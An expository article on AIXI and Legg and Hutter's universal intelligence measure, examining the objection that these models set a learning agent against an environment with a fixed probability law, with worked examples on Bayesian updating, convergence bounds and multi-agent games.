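# The asymmetry between learning agents and fixed environments in formal models of intelligence

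## What do formal models of intelligence mean by an agent and an environment?

A formal model of intelligence is a mathematical description of an agent that acts in a world it does not know in advance and does better as it learns. The best-known is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI is an ideal agent with unlimited computing power that weighs every computable account of its surroundings and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. Shane Legg and Hutter later used the same ideas to define a score called universal intelligence, which adds up how well an agent does across all computable environments. No machine can run AIXI or compute the score exactly, but researchers still use them as ideals to compare real systems with. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report co-written by Legg and Hutter, treats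 the framework as the theoretical end point of machine intelligence.

Both models divide the world into an agent that learns and an environment whose probability law is fixed from the start. In 2015, David Weinbaum and Viktoras Veitas objected that this asymmetry is unwarranted and excludes environments populated by other intelligent agents. The strength of their objection depends largely on definitions, because "environment" has a much broader meaning in these models than in ordinary speech, and a "fixed law" rules out less than one might expect.

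### The interaction loop

The agent and the environment interact in steps. At each step, the agent takes an action and the environment returns a percept, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward. The history is the list of all actions and percepts so far.

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, illustrate the loop with a "Two Coins Game". In each round someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and before they land the player guesses whether 0, 1 or 2 will show heads. The player wins both coins if the guess is correct and nothing otherwise. The player is the agent, the guess is the action, how the coins land is the observation, and the dollar or nothing the player receives is the reward. Everything else, including the coins, the toss and the payout, is the environment.

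The reward also gives the agent its goal. Legg and Hutter considered two alternatives. Building a goal into the agent would limit each agent to a single task, and explaining the goal in language does not work very well with a dog, for example. A reward signal avoids both problems. The tester can set a different task by changing what the environment rewards, without changing the agent.

Two rules describe the whole system. The agent, or policy, is a rule π that gives the probability π(a | h) of each next action a, for every possible history h. The environment is a rule μ that gives the probability μ(e | h, a) of each next percept e, for every history h and latest action a. In the coin game with fair coins, μ gives probability 1/4 to two heads, 1/2 to one head and 1/4 to none, whatever the history. Under μ, the agent also receives a dollar when its guess matches the number of heads, so the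 best policy is to always guess 1.

Multiplying the two rules together, step by step, gives the probability of any complete history, as Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, sets out:

P(a₁e₁a₂e₂…) = π(a₁) · μ(e₁ | a₁) · π(a₂ | a₁e₁) · μ(e₂ | a₁e₁a₂) · …

The definition puts few limits on μ. *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning* (Ng, Yang-Zhao and Cadogan-Cowper, 2024) requires only that μ follow the ordinary rules of probability and that percepts not depend on actions the agent has yet to take. Percepts can depend on anything in the past, so a move the agent made in round 3 may affect what happens in round 500. But μ does not take π as an input, so two agents with different programs face the same probabilities for the next percept if they have made the same moves and received the same percepts.

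How well an agent does is its value, the reward it can expect in total:

V(π, μ) = E( r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + … )

Here rₖ is the reward at step k, and E is the average over all histories that π and μ could produce, each weighted by its probability. Which agent scores higher can depend on how many rounds are counted. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per round with one that explores for 80 rounds at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 per round. After 100 rounds, the first agent has about 90 and the explorer has 36. After 1,000 rounds, the explorer leads by about 936 to 900. The usual remedy is to discount future rewards, multiplying a reward i steps ahead by γ to the power i for some number γ below 1. With γ = 0.95, a reward of 0.7 ten steps away counts as about 0.42, and the agent effectively plans about 20 steps ahead. Any such horizon would be arbitrary for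 a universal score, since some task always needs a longer one. Legg and Hutter therefore drop the discount and admit only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1.

### Fixed laws and stationary environments

Most work in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies agents learning from reward, uses a much narrower kind of environment, the Markov decision process. *Statistical Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, 2025) states its two assumptions separately. The Markov assumption is that the probabilities of the next reward and observation depend only on the current observation and action, not on anything earlier. An observation with this property is called a state. The stationarity assumption is that these probabilities do not change over time, so the same state and action give the same probabilities in round 5 and round 5,000. Under both assumptions, some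 policy that depends only on the current state, and in the same way at every time, does at least as well as any policy that uses the whole history, so an algorithm needs to search only among policies of that kind.

Statisticians also use "stationary" for a process in which the joint probabilities of events stay the same when all times are shifted by the same amount. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes this from time-homogeneity, where only the rule for moving from one state to the next stays the same. A cooling cup of coffee is time-homogeneous but not stationary, because its temperature keeps falling under an unchanging rule. A Markov decision process requires only time-homogeneity.

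Having a fixed law is a weaker condition still, as a toy environment from *Universal Intelligence* shows. The agent chooses "up" or "down" and observes nothing. In round k it receives a reward of 2^(−k) if its action differs from the one before, and 0 otherwise. This law never changes. But the reward depends on an action before the latest one, so the (empty) observation is not a state, and the amount depends on the round, so the environment is not stationary either. To have a fixed law, an environment needs only one unchanging rule from histories to probabilities, and its behavior under that rule can change as the history grows.

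Researchers can often recover the Markov property by including more of the past in the state. Shi describes hourly records from six people with type 1 diabetes, where the task is to choose insulin doses. Two statistical tests rejected the hypothesis that the last one, two or three hours are enough to predict what comes next, but did not reject it for four hours. Treating the last four hours as the state also gave the dosing policy with the best estimated return, about −53 compared with −91 for a policy that used only the last hour. Leike notes that any environment can be modelled with states if the model may have infinitely many hidden states, because whole histories can serve as the states. But then no state ever occurs twice, so requiring the same state to always give the same probabilities places no constraint on the environment. Whether stationarity is a strong assumption therefore depends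 on what the modeller counts as a state.

In AIXI and universal intelligence, an environment is a rule over whole interaction histories, and it need not be stationary or Markovian. Genewein and colleagues stress how much broader this class is than the stationary, Markovian settings standard in machine learning.

### Learning as a change of weights

An agent that knew μ would only have to plan. To learn, it needs some way to represent its ignorance of μ, and in these models that is a Bayesian mixture. The agent starts with a hypothesis class, a set of candidate environments, and gives each candidate ν a positive prior weight w(ν), with the weights adding up to 1. It then forecasts with the weighted average:

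ξ(e | h, a) = Σ w(ν | h) · ν(e | h, a)

The sum runs over all candidates ν, and w(ν | h) is the weight of ν after history h. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009) describe the update in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*. It is Bayes' rule, which multiplies each prior weight by the probability the candidate gave to the percepts that occurred, then rescales the weights to add up to 1.

The coin game is a simple example of this. Suppose the agent considers two hypotheses, that both coins are fair or that each lands heads 90% of the time. The probability of two heads is 0.25 under the first hypothesis and 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 under the second. Each round that ends in two heads therefore multiplies the odds in favour of bias by 0.81/0.25 = 3.24, and three such rounds multiply them by about 34. An agent that started at even odds would then give the biased coins a probability of about 34/35, or 0.97.

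| | Even odds, before | Even odds, after three rounds of two heads | 9 to 1 for fair coins, before | 9 to 1 for fair coins, after three rounds of two heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on biased coins | 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.10 | 0.79 |
| Forecast of two heads | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| Forecast of one head | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| Best guess | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Chance of two heads if the coins are fair | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
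| Chance of two heads if they are biased | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

If the agent starts at even odds, its best guess is 2 from the outset, and the tosses only make it more confident in that guess. If it starts out thinking fair coins are nine times as likely, it guesses 1 at first and changes to 2 after the second round. In both cases the agent's beliefs change a lot while the bottom two rows stay the same. The agent learns only by shifting weight between fixed candidate laws.

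The agent's guesses don't affect the coins, so here it can learn by watching. In most environments, what the agent finds out depends on what it does, so it has to plan its own learning. The mixture makes this possible because a mixture of environments is itself an environment, as Veness and colleagues prove. The agent can therefore plan in ξ just as it would in a known μ.

### Simplicity and AIXI

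Two hypotheses are enough for a coin game, but a general agent needs a class of hypotheses that leaves out as little as possible and a way to set their prior weights. The weights matter because infinitely many laws fit any finite record. Legg and Hutter use the example of 2, 4, 6, 8, the kind of sequence used in intelligence tests. The rule 2k gives 10 next. The polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the four numbers but gives 58. Nearly everyone answers 10 because the first rule is simpler, and the theory quantifies that preference.

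The number is Kolmogorov complexity. For a string x, K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes a universal Turing machine, an idealised general-purpose computer, print x. A trillion zeros have low complexity because a short loop prints them, while a long random string has no description much shorter than itself. The complexity K(ν) of an environment is the length of the shortest program that picks it out from a standard list. Ray Solomonoff's 1964 simplicity prior in effect gives each hypothesis the weight 2^(−K(ν)), so every extra bit of description halves the weight. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (Hutter, 2009) gives an equivalent definition, in which a universal machine runs a program whose bits are chosen by coin flips, and the probability of the data is the probability that the output begins with it. A particular program of n bits has probability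 2^(−n), so the shortest programs contribute the most.

AIXI combines this prior with planning. Its hypothesis class contains every computable environment, along with programs that may stop producing percepts partway. Including these programs lets a single procedure list every member of the class. A computable environment can be random. For example, no program can predict the flips of a fair coin, but a very short one can compute their probabilities. AIXI is the optimal policy in ξ, the mixture of all environments in the class weighted by simplicity. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) defines AIXI the same way.

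To see how AIXI selects an action, write B(h) for the most reward an agent can expect from history h onward, up to some horizon. In the recursive form that Ng and colleagues use, with the mixture in place of a known environment,

B(h) = max over a of Σ ξ(e | h, a) · ( r + B(hae) )

where the sum runs over percepts e, r is the reward in e, and hae is the history with the new action and percept added. The calculation starts at the horizon and works backwards, averaging over what might happen and maximising over what the agent might do, much as a chess program searches ahead. Because hae is a longer history, the weights inside ξ shift within the plan. An action that would reveal which hypothesis is right therefore gets credit for the better choices it makes possible later. Genewein and colleagues point out that AIXI needs no separate bonus for exploring: it explores when it expects the information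 to pay and stops once it is sure enough. No program can carry this out exactly, because none can compute K.

### A score over all computable environments

Legg and Hutter reached their measure from the other end, by collecting definitions of intelligence from psychologists. In Legg and Hutter (2006), in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, they conclude that the emphasis on learning and adapting in those definitions makes no sense for "one fixed and known environment". There must be a range of possibilities that nobody can wholly anticipate. The measure follows directly:

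Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

The sum runs over all computable environments whose total reward is at most 1. (The coin game as described would exceed that limit unless its rewards shrank from round to round.) An agent scores well by doing well in many environments, with simple ones carrying the most weight. Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, scores close to zero because chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many and Deep Blue can do nothing else. A crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward scores higher than Deep Blue.

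The score must average over environments because a sensible agent can fail in any one of them. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who lays out twenty $10 notes, asks "Yes or No?" about each, and hands over the money for every "Yes". By the thirteenth note the intelligent answer is "Yes", but in this game the thirteenth "Yes" gets the player shot. A dim player who had missed the pattern might survive by luck. AIXI would also be shot, but it still attains the highest possible Υ because its mixture uses the same simplicity weights as the score.

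Each term of the sum pairs the agent with one environment, μ, which is the same rule for every agent tested. The environment may still behave very differently with different agents, because they act differently.

### When the forecasts come right

It remains to ask whether an agent that learns in this way ends up with correct forecasts. Solomonoff proved the first result of this kind 14 years after proposing the prior, according to *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, and Hutter extended it to agents that act. Suppose the true environment μ belongs to the hypothesis class and has prior weight w. Then, for any number of steps,

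Σ over steps of E( Σ over e of ( μ(e | h, a) − ξ(e | h, a) )² ) ≤ ln(1/w)

The agent's prediction error at each step is the sum, over all possible percepts, of the squared difference between the percept's true probability and the agent's predicted probability. The expected total of these errors stays below a constant, however many steps the agent takes.

In the proof by Veness and colleagues, the mixture is a sum with w · μ as one of its terms, so it gives any run of percepts at least w times the probability that μ gives it. The logarithm of the mixture's probability is therefore never more than ln(1/w) below the logarithm of μ's. Each forecast adds, on average, at least its squared error to this gap. Because the average gap cannot exceed ln(1/w), the expected squared errors have a finite sum, so the errors must shrink to zero.

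The constant is often small. In the coin game at even odds it is ln 2, about 0.69, and if the true law has a prior weight w of one in a million, it is still only 13.8. Under the simplicity prior it is K(μ) · ln 2, so each extra bit in the description of the true environment adds 0.69. *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction* (Hutter, 2003) uses such a bound to show that the expected number of steps with an error above ε is at most ln(1/w)/ε², though the bound does not determine when those steps occur. For errors above 0.1, the limit is 69 steps in the coin game and about 1,400 for the one-in-a-million law.

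The convergence theorem also covers only the history that the agent produces. The agent's forecasts become accurate for the actions it takes, but it may never learn what other actions would have led to. Leike points out in *Exploration Potential* (2016) that an agent can come to predict the value of its own policy perfectly while its model of the environment stays wrong. Legg and Hutter wrote in 2007 that AIXI converges to optimal performance in any environment where a general agent can, but later work showed that this depends on the prior. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), Meulemans and colleagues recount the case of a "dogmatic" prior, which puts most of its weight on the hypothesis that any departure from a particular policy brings zero reward forever. AIXI with that prior keeps to the policy, predicts its results accurately, and never collects the evidence that would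 correct the hypothesis. The prior gives every computable environment positive weight, so the convergence theorem does not rule this out.

The other condition is that the true environment, μ, belongs to the class. Veness and colleagues prove a more general bound, which gains an extra term when the class does not contain μ. The term measures how far the best available candidate diverges from μ over the whole history. If it stays finite, the forecasts still converge, and if it grows more slowly than the number of steps, they converge on average. If it grows in proportion to the number of steps, the bound does not guarantee either kind of convergence. Leike considers membership a weak condition for the class of all computable environments, since current physics gives no reason to think the universe incomputable. An environment that contains a second AIXI would not meet it, because AIXI is incomputable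 and so lies outside the class it learns over.

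## What is the asymmetry, and why do the models have it?

Weinbaum and Veitas (2015) raise the objection in *Open Ended Intelligence*. They criticize the informal definition that Legg and Hutter's score makes precise: intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They accept that the definition is sensible and practical, but argue that it is less general than it looks because it presupposes a clear boundary between agent and environment, an agent with definite goals, and an environment whose character is fixed before the agent interacts with it.

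### The objection

The charge of asymmetry runs in four steps:

1. The agent changes profoundly, because it accumulates knowledge through learning and adaptation.
2. The environment changes only within a probability distribution that it has from the start, even though the agent does not know that distribution.
3. Other intelligent agents may respond in ways that nobody can determine or infer in advance, at least without some knowledge of their goals.
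4. The definition therefore excludes environments populated by other intelligent agents.

The second step is a claim about a fixed law, not about stationarity. Weinbaum and Veitas also write that the agent cannot change the environment and can only discover its behaviour and respond. That is too strong if it means that actions have no lasting effect, since in these models one action can alter everything that follows. But no action can alter the rule that turns histories into probabilities. Weinbaum and Veitas trace this to Solomonoff's prior, which describes only what the agent knows. In this picture, learning reduces the agent's ignorance of something that was already there.

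The argument depends mostly on its third step, where "determine" and "infer" mean different things. Suppose an agent bargains with a stranger who may want the highest price or a quick sale. The agent cannot infer the stranger's responses in advance, but AIXI does not need to. Each possible goal gives a different candidate law, and AIXI shifts weight between these laws as it sees the stranger's offers. If the difficulty is only that the other agent's goals are unknown, a Bayesian mixture can represent it.

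Weinbaum and Veitas consider a harder case, in which two or more agents meet knowing nothing of each other's goals, and those goals "emerge and consolidate in the course of interaction". On their view, no distribution of responses exists in advance for anyone to discover. Whether a fixed law can cover this case too is a separate question from whether the agent knows the law. In response, they look for an account of intelligence that starts before there is an agent, an environment or a goal.

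### Four differences between agent and environment

The word "asymmetry" covers several differences between the two sides of the model, and a modeller could remove some of them while keeping others.

| | Agent | Environment |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | The model represents its beliefs and how they change | The model gives only a rule for percepts |
| Choice of candidates | Any agent may take the test | The list and its weights are settled before any agent takes the test |
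| Reward | Receives one and tries to maximise it | Issues the reward and has none of its own |
| Computability | No restriction | Must be computable |

Hutter's *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000), the first paper on AIXI, models the agent and environment as two Turing machines joined by two tapes. Each machine writes on the tape that the other reads, and each has a private working tape. Hutter remarks on the "nice symmetry" of this arrangement and adds that the environment may learn from the agent as well, but is "just not forced to learn, whereas the system [the agent] is". The asymmetry is in what the model makes explicit. It gives the agent a prior, a set of weights and a planning formula, but if the environment contains a learner, that learner's beliefs are only implicit in the rule that generates percepts.

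The agent also changes less than the objection suggests. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) point out in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that AIXI's policy is itself fixed and only its actions adapt. They compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons while nothing in the game can rewrite the player. In the coin game, the agent may switch its guess from 1 to 2, but a table of its guesses for every possible run of tosses would never change, because the table already includes the results of the agent's learning.

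*Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2016) sets out the same exchange of inputs and outputs. Its fundamental distinction between agent and environment is that the modeller optimises the agent's dynamics and holds the environment's fixed. In a closed system, where nobody optimises from outside, the part that adapts on shorter timescales can count as the agent with respect to the rest. On this view, the roles depend partly on which side the modeller wants to study.

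Universal intelligence sums over the same list of environments, with the same weights, for every agent, and that list includes environments that are adversarial to particular agents. A proof in *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) uses an environment that can be built against any deterministic, computable agent. It simulates the agent, gives no reward while the agent's actions match the simulation, and gives a reward once they differ. This environment is computable, so it is already on Legg and Hutter's list if its rewards are scaled to add up to at most 1.

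Every computable agent thus has an environment on the list that is built to defeat it. But all the other agents are tested in that environment too, and most of them do well in it by accident. The environment also has a tiny weight if the agent is complicated, because describing it requires describing the agent. Because the list is fixed, a tester can't see which agent is being tested and then give more weight to the environment that defeats it.

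In Hutter's 2000 paper, reward breaks the initial symmetry. Hutter explains that humans will eventually be the environment the system communicates with, and that "we want to dictate what is good and what is wrong". Some of the agent's actions could also serve as rewards for the environment, but the model has no place to record those rewards.

Legg and Hutter later treated placing rewards in the environment as a convenience. In *Universal Intelligence* they write that reward is, strictly speaking, an interpretation of the environment's state. The pain of touching something hot, for example, arises inside the person. A more accurate model would have three parts: an agent, an environment and a separate goal system that observes the environment and issues rewards. They include the goal system in the environment because this is simpler, and they keep it outside the agent's control because a perfect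 agent would otherwise give itself the maximum reward forever. Weinbaum and Veitas similarly observe that an environment does not really give rewards and that its states are better or worse only relative to an agent's goals. Even so, Genewein and colleagues still define an environment in 2026 as a set of dynamics combined with a reward function.

A modeller can quite easily drop this asymmetry. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024) replace the environment with a game that takes one action from each player and gives each an observation and a reward.

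*Universal Intelligence* requires the environment to be computable but allows the agent to be anything that produces actions, including an incomputable function or a human pushing buttons. Legg and Hutter chose that restriction on the environment, whereas the ideal agent's incomputability follows from the mathematics.

The adversarial environment shows why AIXI cannot be computable. Suppose it were. Then an environment that gives no reward while an agent acts as AIXI does, and full reward once it departs, would also be computable, so AIXI would give it some prior weight w. In this environment, AIXI's observations always match what the environment produces, so Bayes' rule never lowers that weight below w. AIXI therefore always expects at least a fraction w of the full reward from departing, while the reward it expects from its own course of action converges to the true value, zero. Eventually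 departing has the higher expected reward, so AIXI departs, because it maximises expected reward. But then AIXI would not be acting as AIXI does, which is a contradiction.

The problem remains even if the agent only has to perform well in the long run. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011) proves that no computable agent eventually acts optimally in every computable environment. To do as well as possible in all computable environments, an agent has to be more powerful than any of them. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls AIXI and similar models "dualistic" for related reasons. In these models, the agent stands outside its environment, has to be larger than it, and is made of different stuff from the things it reasons about.

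This asymmetry in computing power disappears for real machines, because any program that takes the test is computable, and so is every environment it faces. The asymmetry matters for AIXI and for theorems about ideal agents, and it becomes serious when the environment contains a second ideal agent.

### What the modellers gain

Legg and Hutter wanted the class of environments to be as large as possible and considered including every probability law of the right form. They give several reasons for including only the computable ones and for fixing the weights in advance, but these reasons do not all support the same asymmetries.

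#### A class that can carry a prior

The prior weights in a Bayesian mixture have a limited total, so they cannot all be equal when there are infinitely many hypotheses. They can still all be positive if the class of hypotheses is countable, meaning that its members can be put in a numbered list. Wyeth and Hutter, for example, weight item i by 1/(i(i+1)), which gives 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, adding up to 1. The simplicity prior is another example.

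The class of all probability laws is too big for every law to have a positive weight. This is true even of the environments that ignore the agent and give a predetermined sequence of rewards, each 0 or 1. Each sequence gives the binary digits of a number between 0 and 1, and no numbered list contains all of those numbers. At most ten hypotheses can have a weight of 1/10 or more, at most a hundred can have 1/100 or more, and so on, so only countably many can have a positive weight. The rest start at zero, and Bayes' rule never raises a zero weight. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter add that most of the excluded laws are infinitely complex and have little structure for an agent to learn.

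This is a good reason to settle the list and the prior weights before learning begins. It is a weaker reason to require computable environments, because a countable class could include some incomputable ones. It does not support the asymmetries of learning and reward, because Wyeth and colleagues place priors of the same kind on countable classes of games and opponents' strategies, and those opponents can learn and have rewards.

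#### Environments that can run as tests

Psychologists distinguish static intelligence tests, which measure what a person can already do, from dynamic tests, in which a tester sets problems over time and gives feedback after each attempt. Dynamic tests measure learning directly, but they take a lot of the tester's time, and the tester's bias can affect the results. Legg and Hutter hoped to avoid both problems by automating the tester. An automated tester is a program, so the environments have to be computable.

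*Universal Intelligence* sketches two ways to approximate the score. A tester could generate random programs that describe environments, run the agent in each, and weight the results by program length. Or the tester could work through the programs from shortest to longest, since the shortest contribute most to the score. The tester would then have to reset the agent between environments, or the agent could cheat by learning the order of the list.

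All of this requires computable environments but places no requirements on the agent, so it explains one half of the computability asymmetry. An environment program can also contain a learning opponent, which is the usual reply to Weinbaum and Veitas.

The restriction would be a drawback if the real world were incomputable. Legg and Hutter answer that even then, a computable approximation would be very accurate in a huge range of situations. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* calls the restriction "more philosophical" and connects it to the thesis that the universe is computable, possibly with the help of random noise.

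#### A guarantee of convergence

The convergence theorem, which limits the agent's total forecasting error to ln(1/w), requires a fixed law with positive weight w. The law need not be stationary, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* stresses that convergence holds even when the future differs from the past. In that framework the hypotheses are whole "universes", which include other agents and how they learn, and the forecasts still converge if the true universe is in the class. So the guarantee does not require the agent to be the only one that learns or has a reward.

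It also helps less than one might expect, because good forecasts do not ensure good behaviour. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) considers environments in which only one action earns a reward. Suppose there are 1,024 actions and the agent thinks each equally likely to be the right one. The bound on its total forecasting error is ln 1,024, or about 6.9. Yet whatever order it tries the actions in, it will fail 1,023 times in at least one environment before it earns anything. Its forecasts are good throughout, since it rightly expects each new attempt to fail.

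In Hutter's other example, the agent's first action leads either to "heaven", where it gets a reward of 1 at every later step, or to "hell", where it never gets a reward again. The agent cannot know which action leads where, and either choice is catastrophic in one of the two possible environments. No agent can do well in both, so Hutter concludes that we cannot expect AIXI to do so.

The computability asymmetry does not help convergence and can hinder it, because it puts the agent outside the class of computable hypotheses. Wyeth and Hutter note that no hypothesis in that class describes the process that generates AIXI's full history of actions and percepts. This does no harm to a lone AIXI in a computable environment, because it has to predict only the percepts.

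#### Scores on a common scale

IQ compares each person with others of the same age, whose average is set to 100. Legg and Hutter thought a relative measure like this would work badly for machines, because some could outperform others by many orders of magnitude and the population would keep changing with the technology. A score based on contests between machines, like the ratings of chess players, has a similar drawback. Universal intelligence gives each agent a number that does not depend on how any other agent performs.

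To compare agents, the modellers need to use the same list of environments and the same weights for every agent. Each environment's law must also be independent of the agent's program, since otherwise it would be harder to say that two agents had taken the same test. An environment can still contain a learner, provided the learner starts each test in the same condition. For example, a chess program that learns its opponent's style is a fair test for two agents if the tester wipes the program's memory between tests.

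The common scale is not completely objective, because Kolmogorov complexity depends on which universal Turing machine defines program length. Switching machines changes the length of every shortest description by at most a fixed number of bits, but a change of 10 bits multiplies or divides a weight by 1,024. *Universal Intelligence* acknowledges that this can change the ranking of agents. Legg and Hutter expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple reference machines, and wrote that nobody had found an elegant way to choose a standard reference machine.

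### The same word inside the tradition

The people who built these models also describe them as asymmetric. Hutter used the word in 2000 to describe the role of reward, fifteen years before Weinbaum and Veitas used it. In his 2009 list of open problems, he observed that research on several interacting agents mostly calls for "a symmetric setup", in which the other agent is also an AIXI. He added that this setup breaks the assumption that the environment belongs to the class of environments AIXI considers.

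Wyeth and colleagues call the single-agent view asymmetric because it singles out one Bayes-optimal agent, whose actions are the best possible given its prior, and sets it against other agents from a given class. In a symmetric treatment, the agent would have to consider that the others might be Bayes-optimal too. The class would then have to contain the Bayes-optimal strategies, and the prior would have to give them positive weight.

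Wyeth and colleagues object only that the agent does not belong to the class of things it can learn about. They keep the fixed laws, the prior and the list of hypotheses, and they give every player a reward from the outset. Weinbaum and Veitas object more broadly to defining any such class in advance, so enlarging it to include the agent would not satisfy them.

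## Can a fixed probability law describe an environment that learns?

A fixed probability law can describe an environment that learns, because a law over histories gives probabilities for what happens next after every possible past. Suppose a chess player keeps trying the same trap on a friend, who falls for it less and less often. A program that could reproduce how the friend learns would give the probability that the friend falls for the trap after any series of earlier games. The program would not have to change as the friend improved.

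### Three meanings of "fixed"

Calling an environment "fixed" can mean that it is stationary, that one law over histories describes it, or that its law is the same whatever policy the agent follows. The game of matching pennies shows how these meanings differ. In each round, the agent and an opponent choose heads or tails without seeing each other's choice. The agent wins if the choices match, and otherwise the opponent wins.

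| Opponent's rule | Stationary? | One law over histories? | Same law for every agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play heads with probability 0.6 in every round | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Count the agent's past actions and play the opposite of the more frequent one, or tails on a tie | Not if the state is the last few rounds | Yes | Yes |
| Read the agent's program and play the opposite of what it is about to play | Depends on the agent | Only against one given agent | No |

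The counting opponent is a simple learner, but no fixed number of recent rounds is enough to predict it. Suppose both players have chosen tails in each of the last five rounds. If the agent had played four more heads than tails before that, tails is now one ahead and the opponent will switch to heads. If it had played ten more, heads is still five ahead and the opponent will stay with tails. A modeller could make this opponent stationary by using the lead of heads over tails as the state, but the lead can be any whole number, so there would be infinitely many states.

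By contrast, no single rule from histories to probabilities describes the program-reading opponent's behaviour against every agent, because two agents with identical histories may be about to play different coins, and the opponent would then treat them differently. A single rule does describe the adversarial environment that simulates a particular agent, since it contains a copy of that one agent and follows the same rule whoever is playing.

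A single law can also describe what people would ordinarily call a change in the rules, such as an opponent changing tactics in round 100, after three losses in a row, or at a time it picks by rolling a die. An environment lacks a fixed law only if, after some history, what comes next has no definite probabilities.

### Turning the other players into an environment

Wyeth and colleagues show how to turn a game with several players into an ordinary environment for one of them. They call this the player's "subjective environment", and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* calls it a "personal environment".

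The starting point is a game σ, which gives the probabilities of all the players' next percepts after any complete history and any set of current actions. The players act at the same time, and each strategy takes only that player's own history as input. With two players, the law that player 1 faces is

σ₁(e₁ | h₁, a₁) = Σ P(x | h₁) · π₂(a₂ | h₂) · σ(e₁ | x, a₁, a₂)

Here h₁ is what player 1 has done and seen, and x is a complete history, which also includes what player 2 has done and seen, h₂. The sum runs over every x that agrees with h₁ and every action a₂ player 2 might take. The formula therefore averages over everything player 1 cannot see, namely player 2's history and next action.

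The factor P(x | h₁) does not depend on player 1's strategy, even though that strategy helped to produce x. P(x | h₁) is the probability of x divided by the total probability of all the complete histories that agree with h₁. Player 1's strategy depends only on player 1's history, which is the same in all of them, so it contributes the same factor to the probability of each. That factor cancels in the division.

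A small example shows the cancellation. Suppose an opponent picks heads with probability 0.6 in round 1 and repeats that choice forever. The player never sees the opponent's coin and hears only a referee's verdict, which is right 90% of the time. The player chooses heads with some probability p, does in fact play heads, and hears "win". There are two ways this could have happened:

- The opponent played heads and the referee was right, with probability p × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54p.
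- The opponent played tails and the referee was wrong, with probability p × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04p.

The probability that the opponent will play heads in round 2 is therefore 0.54p/(0.54p + 0.04p), or about 0.93. Because p cancels, the result depends on the player having chosen heads, but not on how likely the player was to choose it.

Player 1 can still influence player 2 through its actions. The law is independent of player 1's strategy only because player 2 responds to a history. If player 2 could read player 1's program, π₁ would appear inside π₂ and would not cancel.

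In game theory, a strategy covers every possible history, so an opponent said to have "changed strategy" has usually reached a part of the same strategy that it had not used before. If the game and the other players' strategies are all computable, one program can simulate them together, so the subjective environment is also computable, as *Universal Intelligence* requires.

The agent does not need to know that it has an opponent. It may be unsure of both the rules of the game and how the others play, but each combination of rules and strategies gives one personal environment, so a single prior over environments can cover both kinds of uncertainty. Wyeth and colleagues note that such a prior need not distinguish an opponent from any other part of the environment. AIXI could learn to predict a chess opponent without a separate concept of an opponent.

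A learning opponent can also have a short description. *Universal Empathy and Ethical Bias for Artificial General Intelligence* (2013) puts the length of SARSA, a standard algorithm for learning from reward, at several tens of bytes, and suggests that AIXI could in principle find it as part of its model of the environment. A model without a second agent can fit the same history, but only by treating the other agent's actions as random, even if the world is deterministic. Suppose the algorithm takes 50 bytes (400 bits) to describe and including it removes one bit of uncertainty each round. Under the simplicity prior, the model with the learner starts out 2⁴⁰⁰ times less likely, but its relative odds double each round, so it catches up after 400 rounds.

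If the prior gives the true personal environment positive weight, the usual convergence result applies. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* uses a strong form of it, in which the agent's forecasts become accurate for the whole future under the policy it follows, not just for the next percept. An agent that predicts a learner this way will anticipate how the learner will change.

### Playing against the counting opponent

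The counting opponent shows what an agent gains by knowing, or finding out, how another agent learns. The table shows eight rounds of play between each of three agents and this opponent. Each cell gives the agent's coin first and the opponent's second, with H for heads and T for tails.

| Round | Agent that knows the law | Agent that plays the opponent's most frequent past action | Bayesian agent with two hypotheses |
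|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | T, T: win | H, T: loss | T, T: win |
| 2 | H, H: win | T, T: win | T, H: loss |
| 3 | T, T: win | T, T: win | H, H: win |
| 4 | H, H: win | T, H: loss | H, H: win |
| 5 | T, T: win | T, H: loss | T, T: win |
| 6 | H, H: win | T, H: loss | H, H: win |
| 7 | T, T: win | H, H: win | T, T: win |
| 8 | H, H: win | H, H: win | H, H: win |
| Wins | 8 | 4 | 7 |

The agent that knows the law can always predict the opponent's next coin from the agent's own past actions. When the agent has played heads and tails equally often, the opponent plays tails, so the agent does too. Tails is then one ahead, so the opponent plays heads, the agent matches it, and the counts are level again. The agent therefore alternates between tails and heads and wins every time.

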